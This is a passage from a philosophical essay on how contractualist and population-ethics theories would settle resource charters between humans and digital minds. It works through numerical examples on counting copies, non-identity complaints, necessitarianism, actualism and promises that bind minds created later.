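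Partridge makes a related objection, that Hare gives little or no weight to what Rawls called the strains of commitment. Rawls required the parties to consider whether people could be expected to keep to a principle in real life. Partridge had savings in mind, but the requirement raises the same problem for charter O. Ten people living at 5 would have to stand by a charter that left each of them 45 worse off so that a thousand other minds could exist. Under charter R those thousand minds would never exist, so they could not resent the charter or strain anyone's commitment to it. A Rawlsian can therefore defend a human reserve on grounds of stability even if it lowers the total. This defence fails if the humans under O are too weak for their resentment to threaten stability, unless the Rawlsian also holds that it is wrong to ask people to accept such terms.

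### Extinction or the largest possible population

The derivation assumed that the parties reason from equal chances. According to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Tim Mulgan thinks possible people might take two other approaches, both extreme.

Parties who are very averse to risk may choose that nobody should exist. Any sizeable future population will include some people whose lives are so bad that they would rationally prefer never to have existed. A party who cares only about avoiding the worst will give up any number of good lives to be sure of not having such a bad one. Mulgan thinks the only way to change that party's mind is to deny that there are any such bad lives.

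The effect is sharp under maximin. In R, O and N, somebody on the list never exists and everybody who does exist has a life above 0. The worst place is therefore 0 in all three, so maximin ranks them equally. If one of R's hundred digital minds had a life at −1 and everyone else's stayed the same, maximin would rank R below N, and also below a world with nobody in it.

Mulgan's other extreme is that the parties favour as large a population as possible, even if its members' lives are barely worth living. They will do so if every life above the threshold is better than not existing and they want to exist more than anything else. Finneron-Burns objects that neither result fits the ordinary judgement that there should be some people, but not as many as possible.

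A defender can answer the first extreme by rejecting maximin, as Harsanyi did, and returning to equal chances. A party who reasons this way is also more moderate than one who wants only to exist. She would not exchange charter O for one with 2,000 minds at 10, because the total would fall from 30,050 to about 20,000. But she would exchange it for one with 31,000 minds at 1, even if the ten humans got nothing. Reasoning from equal chances therefore leads her to the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit was trying to avoid.

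Hare expected the right policy to be "fairly restrictive" in practice, because extra people crowd the rest. He added that this depended on how growing size and density affect people, but he did not argue the point there. His guess is reasonable for human beings, who need land, food and quiet. Digital minds might need so little that adding one more would take almost nothing from the others until their numbers were enormous.

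### A thousand minds or one program

All these results depend on there being 1,110 parties, which requires counting each copy as a separate individual. Suppose the thousand digital minds of charter O are copies of one program, which has a single place on the list of possible people, with one life at 30. The hundred minds of R all have different designs and keep their hundred places. There are now 10 + 100 + 1 = 111 parties.

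| Charter | Each copy is a party (1,110 parties) | O's program is one party (111 parties) |
|---|---|---|
| R (reserve) | 4.05 | 40.5 |
| O (open) | 27.07 | 0.72 |
| N (none created) | 0.41 | 4.05 |

Charter R now wins easily, and O comes last, even behind the charter that creates nobody. The computers run the same minds, and each mind's life goes just as well, but O's digital minds now contribute 30 to its total instead of 30,000. If they count as k parties, O's total is 50 + 30k, which first exceeds R's 4,500 at k = 149.

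A third way to count is to treat the program as a single party who has all thousand lives, with a welfare of 30,000. The list would still have 111 places, but O's expected welfare would be about 271, so O would win again. A rule must therefore settle both how many parties a program makes and how much welfare each of them has when several copies run at once.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one run, other things being equal. If that is true, and welfare is proportional to experience, a thousand runs are worth 30,000 whether they count as one party or a thousand, and O wins. But this is a claim about consciousness that the parties would have to accept before they negotiate. Bostrom and Shulman do not infer the number of claims from the amount of experience. They suggest that related copies might share some rights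 and responsibilities as a group, such as those over intellectual property.

One possible rule is to treat copies of a program like identical twins, who begin with the same genes but count as two people because they have separate bodies and lead separate lives. By that standard, copies should count separately once they have done different work and met different people. Anyone applying the rule would still have to decide how far copies must diverge, and what to do with copies that have exactly the same experiences throughout.

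Hare's argument from gladness does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* points out that when a person is glad to exist, it is unclear what she is glad about. She may be glad that a life of this kind exists, which gives her a reason to want more lives like it, unless she values hers for being unique. Or she may be glad that she in particular exists, rather than someone equally fortunate in her place, and it is less clear why that should make her want anyone else to exist. The difference seldom matters among humans, because no two lives are the same, but for a program with a thousand copies it could determine whether the second copy is worth as much as the first.

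Counting designs instead of copies creates another problem. If every distinct program has one place on the list, the makers of O can change one line in each copy, so that the first mind wants there to be at least fourteen stars, the next fifteen, and so on. The list then goes back to 1,110 places and O wins, although the minds are no better off and hardly different. To prevent this, a rule would have to specify how different two programs must be to count separately.

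Someone also has to decide which possible minds the list includes. Three charters yield a short list, and adding minds that nobody would create under any of them increases M without changing the ranking. But if the list includes every program that could ever be written, and there are infinitely many, a party cannot have an equal chance of being each one. The chances must add up to 1, but over an infinite list they would add up to more than 1 if each were above zero, and to zero if each were zero.

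For humans, conception supplies a rough rule for listing the parties, with an exception for twins. Digital minds have no equivalent event. The veil cannot provide a substitute, because it only hides from each party which place on the list is hers, so the list must already be complete. The parties cannot vote on the rule either, because the rule determines who votes, with 1,110 parties under one rule and 111 under the other.

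## Representing positions instead of particular minds

Including every possible person as a party to the contract requires first deciding how to count them. Another approach is to have each party represent a position, such as "whoever turns out to be a digital mind under this charter", instead of a particular individual. Legislatures do something similar when they protect employees from dangerous machinery without knowing who will take the jobs.

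### Trustees for whoever comes to exist

Rawls's parties could choose principles that prevented their own births. Finneron-Burns considers replacing them with trustees, who choose on behalf of future people but are not future people themselves. If a trustee represents Ann, who would otherwise be born in 2150, the trustee may choose a principle under which Ann is never born, and the problem returns. A trustee therefore has to represent whoever comes to exist rather than a particular person.

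Jeffrey Reiman defended a Rawlsian answer to the non-identity problem in 2007. Finneron-Burns cites him among those who would limit the parties to people who do or will exist, because nobody else has interests. Martin (2024) reports in *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem* that Reiman concluded acts in non-identity cases are unfair to the future people they produce. On that view, the 14-year-old girl's son could call his bad start unfair, even though he would not have existed without it.

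Finneron-Burns objects that trustees would not live under the principles they choose, so they would not feel the strains of commitment. People choosing for others may take risks they would refuse for themselves. One could stipulate that trustees never impose a burden they would not bear, but Finneron-Burns thinks this turns them into impartial observers, and Rawls rejected an impartial observer's approval as the standard of justice.

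Someone less attached to Rawls might not mind that. A worse defect for a charter is that trustees repeat the reasoning that led to charter N. A trustee who is sure her client will exist will choose N, just as a party sure of her own existence did.

### Reasons that anyone in a position would have

Someone who applies Scanlon's test asks what objections others could raise, often without knowing who those others are. Scanlon therefore has her rely on generic reasons, which are the reasons people have because of their situation, described in general terms. *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) gives examples such as wanting some privacy, security against injury and control over one's own body. Kumar calls a position described by such reasons a standpoint.

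Scanlon has suggested that future people can object in the same way. *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024) quotes him on the position of someone who lives in very bad conditions because of a policy without which they would never have existed. He said it was "not obvious" to him that people in this position have no objection, but he had not worked out a view.

Kumar gives one, using a case of Parfit's. A community can choose between a safe energy policy and a risky one that will make life slightly better over the next century. Under the risky policy, the community buries nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for a few centuries. Much later an earthquake releases the radiation, and thousands of people get an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about forty. Their lives are worth living, and they would never have existed under the safe policy.

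Kumar argues that choosing the risky policy wrongs these people. An act can wrong someone without harming her. A driver who speeds past a child learning to ride a bicycle wrongs the child even if the car doesn't hit her. Risk also depends on how we describe the person who faces it. Suppose a couple ignores a doctor's advice to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects, and has a healthy child. Kumar says they still put their child at risk, because the risk attached to "the child they will have", and they had no way of knowing which child that would be. The energy policy likewise puts at risk "people who will live in the further future", and anyone who fits that description can say the policy wronged her.

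A position can also stay empty because nobody with the threatened interests ever exists. Kumar says that the choice was still wrong in that case, although it wronged no one. Makers who approved a design for a mind that would suffer terribly would therefore have acted wrongly even if funding ended before anyone ran it.

Parfit imagined that the person with the short life would be glad to exist and, if told that his mother had violated one of his rights by conceiving him, would waive that right. Kumar grants that such people cannot wholly regret the choice, but thinks they can still blame those who made it. On his view, whether the choice was permissible depends on what people in that position could be expected to object to, not on how the actual people later feel. This standard is useful for judging a charter, because a maker could design a mind to be glad of almost anything.

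Kumar's account assumes beings who can assess reasons and govern their lives by them. A digital mind might be able to suffer without being able to do either. Unless it is extended, the account does not give such a mind a standpoint of its own.

### Leaving existence out of the argument

Finneron-Burns accepts most of this but sees a problem if wanting to exist is one of the generic reasons, because a creator could then always appeal to it. In her example, Hilary knows that any child she conceives this summer will be blind, conceives anyway and has a son, Ian. Ian might object to a principle that allowed this, but he would not exist if Hilary had followed a principle that forbade it. His interest in existing would then seem to cancel his objection.

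She replies that existence is not an interest. A person must exist to have interests, and nobody occupies the position of not existing. She adds that if people could reject a principle because it would prevent their existence, every principle could be rejected. Even a rule about taking walks affects who meets whom, and so who is born. Whether we permit walks or forbid them, someone who would otherwise have been born could object.

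If existence is not an interest, Ian can complain about the conditions he lives in, even though the principle he rejects led to his birth. Hilary cannot answer him by pointing out that he exists. And the other children she might have had cannot complain that they were never born.

Finneron-Burns thinks Ian could object even if existence did benefit him. She compares him to a slave owner, who profits from slavery but can still reject it as unfair. The comparison doesn't fully support her claim, because the slave owner objects to unfairness, whereas people born into a world short of resources object to their own low quality of life. If existence counts as a benefit to them, it can be weighed directly against what they lack.

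Finneron-Burns has a further argument for keeping existence out of the creator's defence. People who use up resources cannot say they did it for the sake of those who were born as a result, because they did not know who those people would be. This argument works for an energy policy but fails for digital minds. A maker can write a complete specification and run it because she wants that particular mind to exist. Against such a maker, Finneron-Burns has to rely entirely on the claim that existence is not an interest.

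### Whether a type can complain

Martin asks who has the complaint when a contract considers positions. The type "future person" is a doubtful answer, because reasons are reasons for somebody and Scanlon's theory concerns what we owe to one another, not to descriptions. On Martin's reading, general descriptions are mainly a way of coping with ignorance. An employer who learns that her employee has unusual needs should respond to those needs, not to a standard employee's.

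Alternatively, the complaint might belong to a particular person, who objects that people of her type are worse off than people of that type would otherwise have been. Martin tests this with a medical case. A planner must set up a programme for patients with a rare, painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B but costs more, which leaves less money for other care. The patients differ medically, so a programme using A would admit different people from one using B. Future patients as a type do worse under B. But a patient whom only B can help badly wants the planner to choose B, and it would be strange to say that she objects to B on the grounds that patients in general would do better under A.

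Kumar might answer that we know far less about future people than this planner knows about her patients. If she couldn't tell which treatment suited which patients, then for all she knew each of them might benefit from A, and each would have their own reason to want it. Martin agrees about the patients but denies that future people are in the same situation, because we know that a world that has used up its resources would contain different people from one that has conserved them, so nobody who would live in one could live in the other.

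The same is true of charters R and O. Digital minds have a welfare of 40 under R and 30 under O, but no digital mind exists under both charters, so none of O's minds has a loss of 10 to complain about. Martin's argument seems right about complaints of being worse off, but it leaves open another kind of complaint.

### Badly off without being worse off

A non-comparative complaint is an objection to being badly off, even if no alternative would have been better for the person objecting. Kumar says that people's objections to a principle depend on judgments of this sort. Martin's German paper describes two other versions. Jussi Suikkanen appeals to particular kinds of suffering, such as heatstroke or malaria, and R. Jay Wallace to basic interests in things like food, shelter, education and freedom from constant insecurity. People living under a principle can complain if it leaves these interests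 unmet, but as with any objection in Scanlon's test, the complaint fails if every alternative would give somebody else a stronger complaint.

Martin finds it hard to explain why someone whose life is worth living should have a complaint. If the good things in a future person's life never make up for the bad, she has a complaint even if she is very happy and suffers only a little, and we should stop having children unless someone else has a stronger complaint against stopping. But if the good can make up for the bad, a person with a worthwhile life has no complaint, and the non-identity problem remains unsolved.

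Wallace takes a middle position, on which other goods cannot make up for the lack of a few basic ones. Martin worries that this assumes people are entitled to these goods, when the contract was supposed to establish what they are entitled to. Wallace's position may also override the judgement of the person concerned. If she thinks the good in her life outweighs her lack of schooling, defenders of a theory that is meant to take her point of view seriously should hesitate to complain on her behalf.

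It is also hard to say how much counts as enough. If the standard is high, parents who are poor or live in a country at war may wrong a child by having one, even if the child's life will be happy. Their wish for a family might outweigh the child's complaint, but Martin finds this odd, because under the theory even the child's own happiness cannot outweigh it. If the standard is low, we can use up resources freely as long as we leave later generations the bare minimum. Martin concludes that only people whose lives are bad for them overall have plausible complaints about welfare.

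That conclusion may be too strong. A person can say that her life is worth living and that she should have had enough to eat, and in saying the first she does not seem to withdraw the second. The difficulty of deciding where to set the standard is more serious, and it is worse for minds whose makers choose what they need.

### Parfit's other answers

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, doubted that complaints by people who actually exist could explain what is wrong in these cases. He compared two women. Any child Sarah has will die at forty of a disease with no earlier effects. If Clare conceives now, her child will have the same disease, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare should wait. Yet if neither waits, both women treat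 their children the same way. Parfit concluded that Clare's act is wrong because of the other child she could have had.

A defender of non-comparative complaints can reply that both children might complain of dying young, but the complaint is harder for Sarah to avoid, since she would have to have no child, while Clare need only wait. This reply works as long as Sarah badly wants a child. If she only mildly wants one, it seems to follow that she wrongs her child by giving him forty good years, which is hard to believe.

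Parfit suggested two ways of including the child Clare could have had. The earlier one, which he restates in *Responses*, is to let people reject some principles on impartial grounds, because following them would make things go much worse. On this proposal, Scanlon could keep his rule that people object only to burdens on individuals, except in cases like the energy policies. Martin thinks this is a major concession, because the rule follows from the idea that we must justify our conduct to each person. With the exception, an act may be wrong without wronging anyone.

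In the 2017 paper, Parfit called his original appeal to impersonal principles "a bad mistake" and instead preferred what he called a Wide Person-Affecting Principle. On this principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, and being created with a life worth living counts as a benefit. Clare would benefit people more by waiting, because the child she would have later would live eighty years, while the different child she would conceive now would live forty. This explanation appeals to what is good for people, who need not be the same people in both outcomes.

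Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, treat this benefit as grounds for a claim. Finneron-Burns had argued that not creating people wrongs nobody, because nobody then exists to bear a burden. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. If we had created someone with a good life, she would have been glad of it. They think we can count the reasons she has in the outcome where she exists against a principle under which she never exists.

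Those who think a possible person has a claim to be created do not have to say that her claim is as strong as that of someone already alive. This helps answer Finneron-Burns's worry that every principle could be rejected. A rule about walks and its opposite would each leave out some possible people, but the claims on each side would often be similarly strong, so other considerations could decide between the rules. It is still doubtful, though, that we fail someone by not doing her good if she never exists. Finneron-Burns can agree that a person's life would be good for her and still deny that we owe it to her.

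### Three charters and a threshold of 35

Suppose that anyone with a welfare below an arbitrary threshold of 35 has a non-comparative complaint. Under charter O, the humans have a welfare of 5, which is 30 below the threshold, and the thousand digital minds have a welfare of 30, which is 5 below it. Everyone under R and N is above the threshold. O's inhabitants can therefore reject O, because nobody would have a complaint under R or N.

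Unlike the trustee, someone who uses this test can take the digital minds' side against the charter that created them. The minds have standing because of how they live under O, even though they would not have existed under R. But the test gives no basis for choosing between R and N. The hundred minds of R live above the threshold, so neither creating them nor leaving them out wrongs anyone.

The result depends on where the threshold lies:

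| Threshold | Who falls below it | Charters left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or lower | nobody under any charter | R, O and N |
| above 5, up to 30 | O's humans | R and N |
| above 30, up to 40 | everyone under O | R and N |
| above 40, up to 45 | everyone under O and the digital minds of R | N |

Martin's difficulty arises with both low and high thresholds. Even O passes if the threshold is very low. With a threshold of 41, R fails because its digital minds fall one unit short, although their lives are nearly as good as those of the humans under N.

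In the two middle rows, the test supports a human reserve only as large as needed to keep each human above the threshold. With a threshold of 35, humans at 36 would have no more complaint than humans at 50. So the test could justify giving every human a decent minimum, but not giving humanity a fixed 10% of everything.

Parfit proposed a principle in the 2017 paper that can break the tie between R and N: it is wrong to make things go much worse if some other act would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw. R is not worse than N for anyone, since the humans gain 5 each and the digital minds have good lives. If R has no other flaw and is a much better outcome, choosing N is wrong. The principle gives no reason to prefer O to R, because O is worse for the humans.

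Claims to exist also favour R, at least with these numbers, because R faces the weakest individual objection. If a mind left uncreated has a claim equal to the welfare it would have had, and this claim weighs as much as the same loss to someone alive, then the strongest objection to R is 30, from one of O's minds. The strongest objection to N is 40, from one of R's minds, and the strongest objection to O is 45, from a human who would have had 50 under R.

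This support is fragile. If just one of O's digital minds had a life at 46, it would have a claim of 46 against R, even though R never creates it. O would then become the hardest charter to reject, with the humans still at 5. Anyone able to propose a charter could therefore defeat a human reserve by including a single, sufficiently happy mind. Giving claims to exist half weight would not prevent this, but the mind would need a life above 90.

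### Needs that a maker chooses

The threshold of 35 applied to both humans and digital minds. For humans, a standard like Wallace's can rely on needs that people everywhere share, such as food, water and shelter. A digital mind needs none of these, though it may need electricity, hardware and protection from tampering. Its other needs depend largely on how it was built.

Generic reasons do not solve the problem, because they depend partly on a person's aims and abilities. A maker who designs a mind's aims also designs the reasons that anyone in its position would have. Suppose a new charter gives the humans a welfare of 35 and leaves a thousand digital minds at 30. If the threshold is 35 for everyone, the minds can reject the charter. If their makers redesign them so that 25 meets all their needs, and their threshold falls to 25, they can no longer object, even though their welfare is still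 30.

We could avoid lowering the threshold by describing the position broadly, as that of "a digital mind", and asking what digital minds in general have reason to want. But Martin's medical case was an argument against broad descriptions, because they credit people with reasons they don't have. A narrower description, "a digital mind that needs very little", avoids that mistake, but the maker chose to create a mind that fits it. We could instead set a standard of need that ignores what the mind wants, but then we would have to explain why a contented mind has a complaint.

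Designing minds with large needs has the opposite effect. A mind that needed a welfare of 60 would have a complaint under any charter that gave it less. If Finneron-Burns is right that those who never exist have no standing, its makers could avoid the complaint by not creating the mind. Makers who wanted to pass the test easily would therefore build minds that need almost nothing.

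## Counting only those who exist whatever is chosen

Makers can sway a contract test through the minds they design only if those minds are parties to it. The simplest way to stop them is to admit only necessary people, who exist under every option. Necessitarianism is the view that only these people count. In a first decision about digital minds, the necessary people are the living humans, ten of them in the example. Behind the veil, Rawls's parties know that they will exist but not whether they will be digital minds, while these ten know that they are human.

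### Who counts, and when

People usually defend the restriction with a slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it says we are in favour of "making people happy" but "neutral" about "making happy people". If nobody has a duty to create a happy mind, a mind that never exists has no complaint, and it seems natural not to count it as a party to the contract.

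The slogan does not by itself justify leaving out the minds that a charter will create, since they too will be happy or unhappy. Two other restrictions are presentism, which counts only those alive now, and actualism, which counts everyone who ever actually exists but not those who only might have existed.

| | Human alive now | Human who will be born whatever happens | Digital mind that the chosen charter creates | Digital mind that nobody creates |
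|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | counts | does not count | does not count | does not count |
| Necessitarianism | counts | counts | does not count | does not count |
| Actualism | counts | counts | counts | does not count |

In *What is Moral Actualism?*, Bax (2023) defends presentism, calling it temporal actualism. Bax argues that we owe nothing to people who don't exist yet, much as nobody owes fidelity to a future soulmate before meeting them. The comparison works better for duties of loyalty than for duties of safety. A builder who fits a faulty boiler in a nursery does wrong even if the children it will poison haven't been born yet. Bax could reply that people alive now may hold themselves to general standards, such as acting kindly, without owing this to anyone in particular. But then a charter protects future digital minds only as far as present people happen to care about them.

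### Why actualism depends on the choice

Actualism counts everyone who will live under the charter, which makes it look like the fairest of the three, but the choice of charter determines who those people are. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, gives a case with only two options, in which actualism permits an act only if we don't perform it. We can create Misery, a person whose life would be miserable, or create nobody, and our choice affects no one else. If we create Misery, she actually exists and would have been better off never existing, so we have done wrong. If we don't, neither option is better or worse for any actual person, so creating her would have been permissible.

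Erik Carlson objected to theories that produce this kind of result in *Consequentialism Reconsidered* (1995). They violate normative invariance, the principle that an action's moral status doesn't depend on whether anyone performs it. The principle has practical appeal because someone who asks whether she may do something wants an answer before she does it, and it is little help to hear that the answer depends on what she does.

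Caspar Hare (not R. M. Hare) argued this point in *Voices from Another World* (2007). In one of his cases, as Bax retells it, Kate has to create either Jack or Jane, both of whom would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer not to exist. Whichever one she creates is the actual person, so actualism implies that she should have created the other. In Spencer's harsher version, one of the two would be even more miserable than the other. If we create the less miserable person, actualism implies that we should have created the more miserable one.

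Caspar Hare concluded that what matters is sometimes what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, even if that person never exists. His view leads back to representing positions, which raises problems for minds whose makers choose their needs.

An actualist can reply that normative invariance is false. *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008) offers five counterexamples to it and argues that any version weak enough to survive them has no force. Gustafsson concedes less in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable*, suggesting that violations of invariance need not worry us much as long as people can still comply with morality. That helps the actualist with Misery, since we comply by not creating her, but not with Kate, who does wrong whatever she does.

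In his own reply, Spencer accepts that an option may be permissible because we choose it, but denies that an option can be permissible only if we don't choose it. On this view, which he calls stable actualism, creating Misery is wrong whether or not we do it. Not creating a happy person is still permissible if we don't create her, but it would have been wrong if we had, because she would then exist and existing would be better for her.

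The trouble for a charter comes from the half that Spencer keeps. Suppose an actualist adds up the welfare of everyone who actually exists, and counts a person's welfare as 0 under any charter where that person would never have existed.

| Charter actually chosen | Whose welfare counts | Total under R | Total under O | Total under N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | the humans and R's 100 minds | 4,500 | 50 | 450 |
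| O | the humans and O's 1,000 minds | 500 | 30,050 | 450 |
| N | the humans | 500 | 50 | 450 |

If the makers adopt R or O, the people who then exist do best under the charter adopted. Only N fails this test, because the ten humans would have been better off under R. Stable actualism gives the same results, since no charter in the table is permissible only when it is not chosen. Actualism therefore rules out N but permits whichever of R and O the makers choose.

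### What the humans choose on their own

Necessitarianism avoids this because the list of parties is the same in every row. The ten humans compare 50 under R with 45 under N and 5 under O, and all choose R. They need no veil or average, and they don't repeat the mistake of the equal-chance party, who chose N although it was worse for everyone who lived under it.

The humans would make the same choice whatever happened to the digital minds. If R's hundred minds lived at 1 instead of 40, the humans would still choose R. If another charter gave the humans 51 and kept the minds at −40, in lives much worse than nothing, the humans would choose that charter.

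Addition Plus, a case from Roberts (2018) in *Modal Ethics*, shows the same indifference on a small scale. Roberts uses it to argue, against actualism, that even merely possible people have moral status. In Spencer's figures, one person can live alone with a welfare of 10, or we can add a second person. If we add her, either the first has 11 and the second 1, or both have 5. If only the first person counts, the outcome with 11 and 1 is best, even though the second person will exist in that outcome and could have had 5.

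Shulman and Bostrom raise a broader objection to what they call a strict person-affecting view, on which we have duties only to existing people. The view would imply that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and perhaps a reason not to if doing so would make people alive now worse off. They think most people would reject the view for this reason.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that this conflates the claim that making happy people is neutral with the claim that an action is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and so care about the climate without any duty to create happy minds. This is a fair defense of Narveson's slogan but not of necessitarianism, which needs more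 than the slogan to keep created minds out of the contract.

The reasoning in the climate example also applies to humans. A charter might last for centuries and would affect who meets whom as much as any energy policy does, so most humans born under it would be contingent people, just like the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom similarly say that a person-affecting view gives no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries (minds that convert resources into well-being very efficiently) if the humans who would suffer belong to a future generation whose membership depends on the choice. A contract among necessary people can therefore support a reserve for the humans now alive, but it gives their great-grandchildren no more standing than the digital minds that the reserve excludes.

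Shulman and Bostrom expect weaker versions of this view to have wider appeal. One version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. In the example, a total that included digital minds would be higher under R than under O only if each human counted for about 58 of them, which is much more than most people would mean by extra weight. Another version adds a strong reason to avoid creating bad lives, which would rule out the charter with minds at −40 but not the one with minds at 1. They also suggest that people who are unsure about population ethics should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if they think spending everything on super-beneficiaries would probably be better. This supports a human reserve as a hedge against moral error, which doesn't require excluding anyone from the contract.

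### Once the minds exist

Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of how to regard the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries from the question of how to respond if they already exist. Narveson's slogan applies only to the first, because once the minds exist, making them happy is making people happy.

Necessitarianism's own rule has the same consequence. Suppose the humans adopt R, the makers run the hundred minds, and somebody then proposes to redistribute resources. All 110 now exist whatever is decided, so they are all necessary people and belong at the second meeting.

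The humans might still defend favouring themselves in two ways. First, they could appeal to a principle that lets people give more to members of their own community than to strangers, as most states do. Shulman and Bostrom consider this principle and point out that it wouldn't exclude digital minds who had become part of the community as administrators, advisers or factory workers. R's minds do the work that makes the humans richer than they would be alone, so the humans could hardly call them strangers. Second, the humans could argue that the reserve already belongs to them. Many deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, forbid taking one person's possessions to benefit another. But the contract was supposed to settle who is entitled to what, so a party at the second meeting can ask why the first meeting's division should count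 as ownership.

Let the proposal be a transfer that raises each digital mind from 40 to 46 and lowers each human from 50 to 10.

| | Each human | Each digital mind | Average welfare | Worst-off position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R with its reserve | 50 | 40 | 40.9 | 40 |
| R after the transfer | 10 | 46 | 42.7 | 10 |

The minds gain 600 in total and the humans lose 400, so an equal-chance party votes to abolish the reserve. She would do so for any gain above 4 per mind, or above 0.4 per mind if there were a thousand minds. This time, nobody can object that she wrongly takes her existence for granted, because the same 110 people exist either way.

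Maximin supports keeping the reserve, since the transfer would lower the worst position from 40 to 10. Scanlon's test does too if only the size of each loss matters, because no mind's loss of 6 outweighs a human's loss of 40.

Maximin protects the humans less well if smaller transfers are possible. Under R the digital minds are the worst off, so maximin favours taking from the humans until the two groups are level. If the minds still gain 3 units of welfare for every 2 the humans lose, both groups end up at about 41.3. Maximin therefore stops the humans from falling to 10, but it doesn't leave them with the 50 they chose R to get.

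### Foreseeing the second meeting

Suppose that at the first meeting the humans expect an equal-chance contract to govern the second. They then expect R to give them 10 rather than 50, and since N gives them 45, they create nobody. They would also create nobody if they expected maximin with small transfers, because R would then give them 41.3, which is still less than 45. Yet R with its reserve would have been better for every human than N, and would have given a hundred minds good lives.

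*The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson 2024) describes a smaller case with the same structure. You can leave Alice as the only person, with a welfare of 3, or you can create Bob and then choose between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5 or giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. Once Bob exists, his interests count, so a utilitarian gives Alice 2 and Bob 5 because that total is larger. If you know this in advance and only Alice counts for now, you won't create Bob, and Alice ends up with 3 when she could have had 4.

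Gustafsson uses the case against actualism. If Bob never exists, Alice is the only actual person, yet following actualism means making a series of choices that is worse for her than the opposite choices would have been. Necessitarianism fails in the same way, because Alice is the only necessary person at the first choice and Bob becomes one at the second. Counting Bob from the start wouldn't help Alice, since a total utilitarian would create him and leave her with 2. But the utilitarian could point to what Bob gains, whereas the necessitarian has made things worse for the only person she was considering at the first choice.

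Choosing the best plan and hoping to follow it through doesn't help either. Gustafsson considers agents who create Bob because the best plan for Alice includes creating him, but who depart from the plan once he exists and leave her with 2. Humans who adopted R in the same way would end up at 10.

Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) turns this kind of prediction into a moral argument. As Shulman and Bostrom summarise it, beings with some combination of greater moral status, power and potential for well-being would have a dominant claim to scarce resources once they existed. Humans would then have to hand over resources, possibly all of them, which gives humans a reason to oppose creating such beings. The reason is at least "human-relative", meaning humans have it even if an impartial observer wouldn't.

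On this argument, the fact that the new beings would deserve the resources is a reason to prevent them from existing. That may look ungenerous, but people reason this way without obvious fault. A couple may decide against a third child because that child would have as good a claim to their time and money as the first two, and we don't accuse them of wronging anyone. As with the third child, the argument works even if the new claims are no stronger than the old ones. In the example, no digital mind has a higher moral status than a human, and the humans lose because there are a hundred minds and each gains a little.

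An impartial critic can still object that the humans' loss is small compared with what the minds would have had, since the total is 4,700 after the transfer and 450 under N. The only reply available on Agar's argument is that the humans are entitled, at this stage, to consider themselves. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan will probably agree, but someone who thinks a good life benefits the person who gets it probably won't.

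Even on its own terms, the argument supports N only against R after the transfer. It gives the humans no reason to refuse R if the reserve will last.

### A promise made before creation

The humans would therefore like to bind the second meeting. Suppose they adopt R and write into the charter a promise that nobody may reduce the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom see a practical problem and a moral one with such an arrangement. It may be hard to keep stable when its beneficiaries are outnumbered and outpaced, and a compromise that looks attractive beforehand may not be permissible to carry out when the time comes. Makers might secure the promise by building minds that want to keep it, but suppose they don't, and the minds simply find themselves bound by it.

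The humans made the promise to one another, but it burdens digital minds that didn't exist at the time. Bargaining theories of the contract, which set each party's share by its power to refuse a deal, give opposite results before and after creation. Before it, the humans can set the terms because they can refuse to create anybody. Afterwards, the minds may have more power. Shulman and Bostrom remark that this approach comes close to "might makes right". Under it, the promise would only preserve the balance of power from the day the humans made it.

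A better defence is that the minds owe their existence to the promise, because without it the humans would have chosen N. A mind living at 40 may well be glad of that. But the same defence would justify binding minds living at 1, whose makers could say just as truly that they would otherwise have created nobody. If Finneron-Burns is right that existence is not an interest, the minds' existence doesn't count in the promise's favour at all.

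The humans can also say that they relied on keeping their reserve when they gave up a secure 45, and that it would be unfair to leave them at 10 for having created the minds. This seems a good reason, but it supports a smaller reserve than the one they promised themselves. It entitles them to at least the 45 they would have had if they had created nobody, but the remaining 5 comes from the minds' work. Cutting the reserve to 45 would raise each mind to 40.75, at the same rate of exchange as before.

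Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such arrangements by asking whether we would accept them among humans. They also cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status however they came to exist. The promise therefore can't rest on the idea that people who were born matter more than people who were made, although it can still rest on people's reliance on it. Workers pay for pensions that governments promised before those workers were born. Most people think retirees who planned their lives around a pension have a claim to it, but few think the claim holds however heavy the burden on workers becomes.

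With R's figures the burden is light, since each mind loses 6 if the promise is kept and each human would lose 40 if it were broken. A mind who applied Scanlon's test could accept the reserve for that reason, even without a promise. The promise matters only when each mind stands to lose more than each human. Suppose a hardware shortage leaves each mind at 5, and only the reserve could bring them up to 50, which would still leave each human 40 worse off. Each mind now loses 45 if the promise is kept, and an agreement made before she existed is a poor justification to offer her for that loss.

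A promise with an exception for such shortages would be easier to justify to the minds, but the humans would then have to judge in advance how likely a shortage was. If a shortage would leave the humans at 10, and they would otherwise keep their 50, their expected welfare is higher under R than the 45 they would have under N as long as they put the chance of a shortage below one in eight.

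## Servants designed to want to serve

Humans who fear that digital minds will abolish their reserve could build minds that would never want to, or even minds that love serving them. Critics call such minds slaves, even if they are happy. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argued that they need not be slaves if their makers design them from the start to want to serve.

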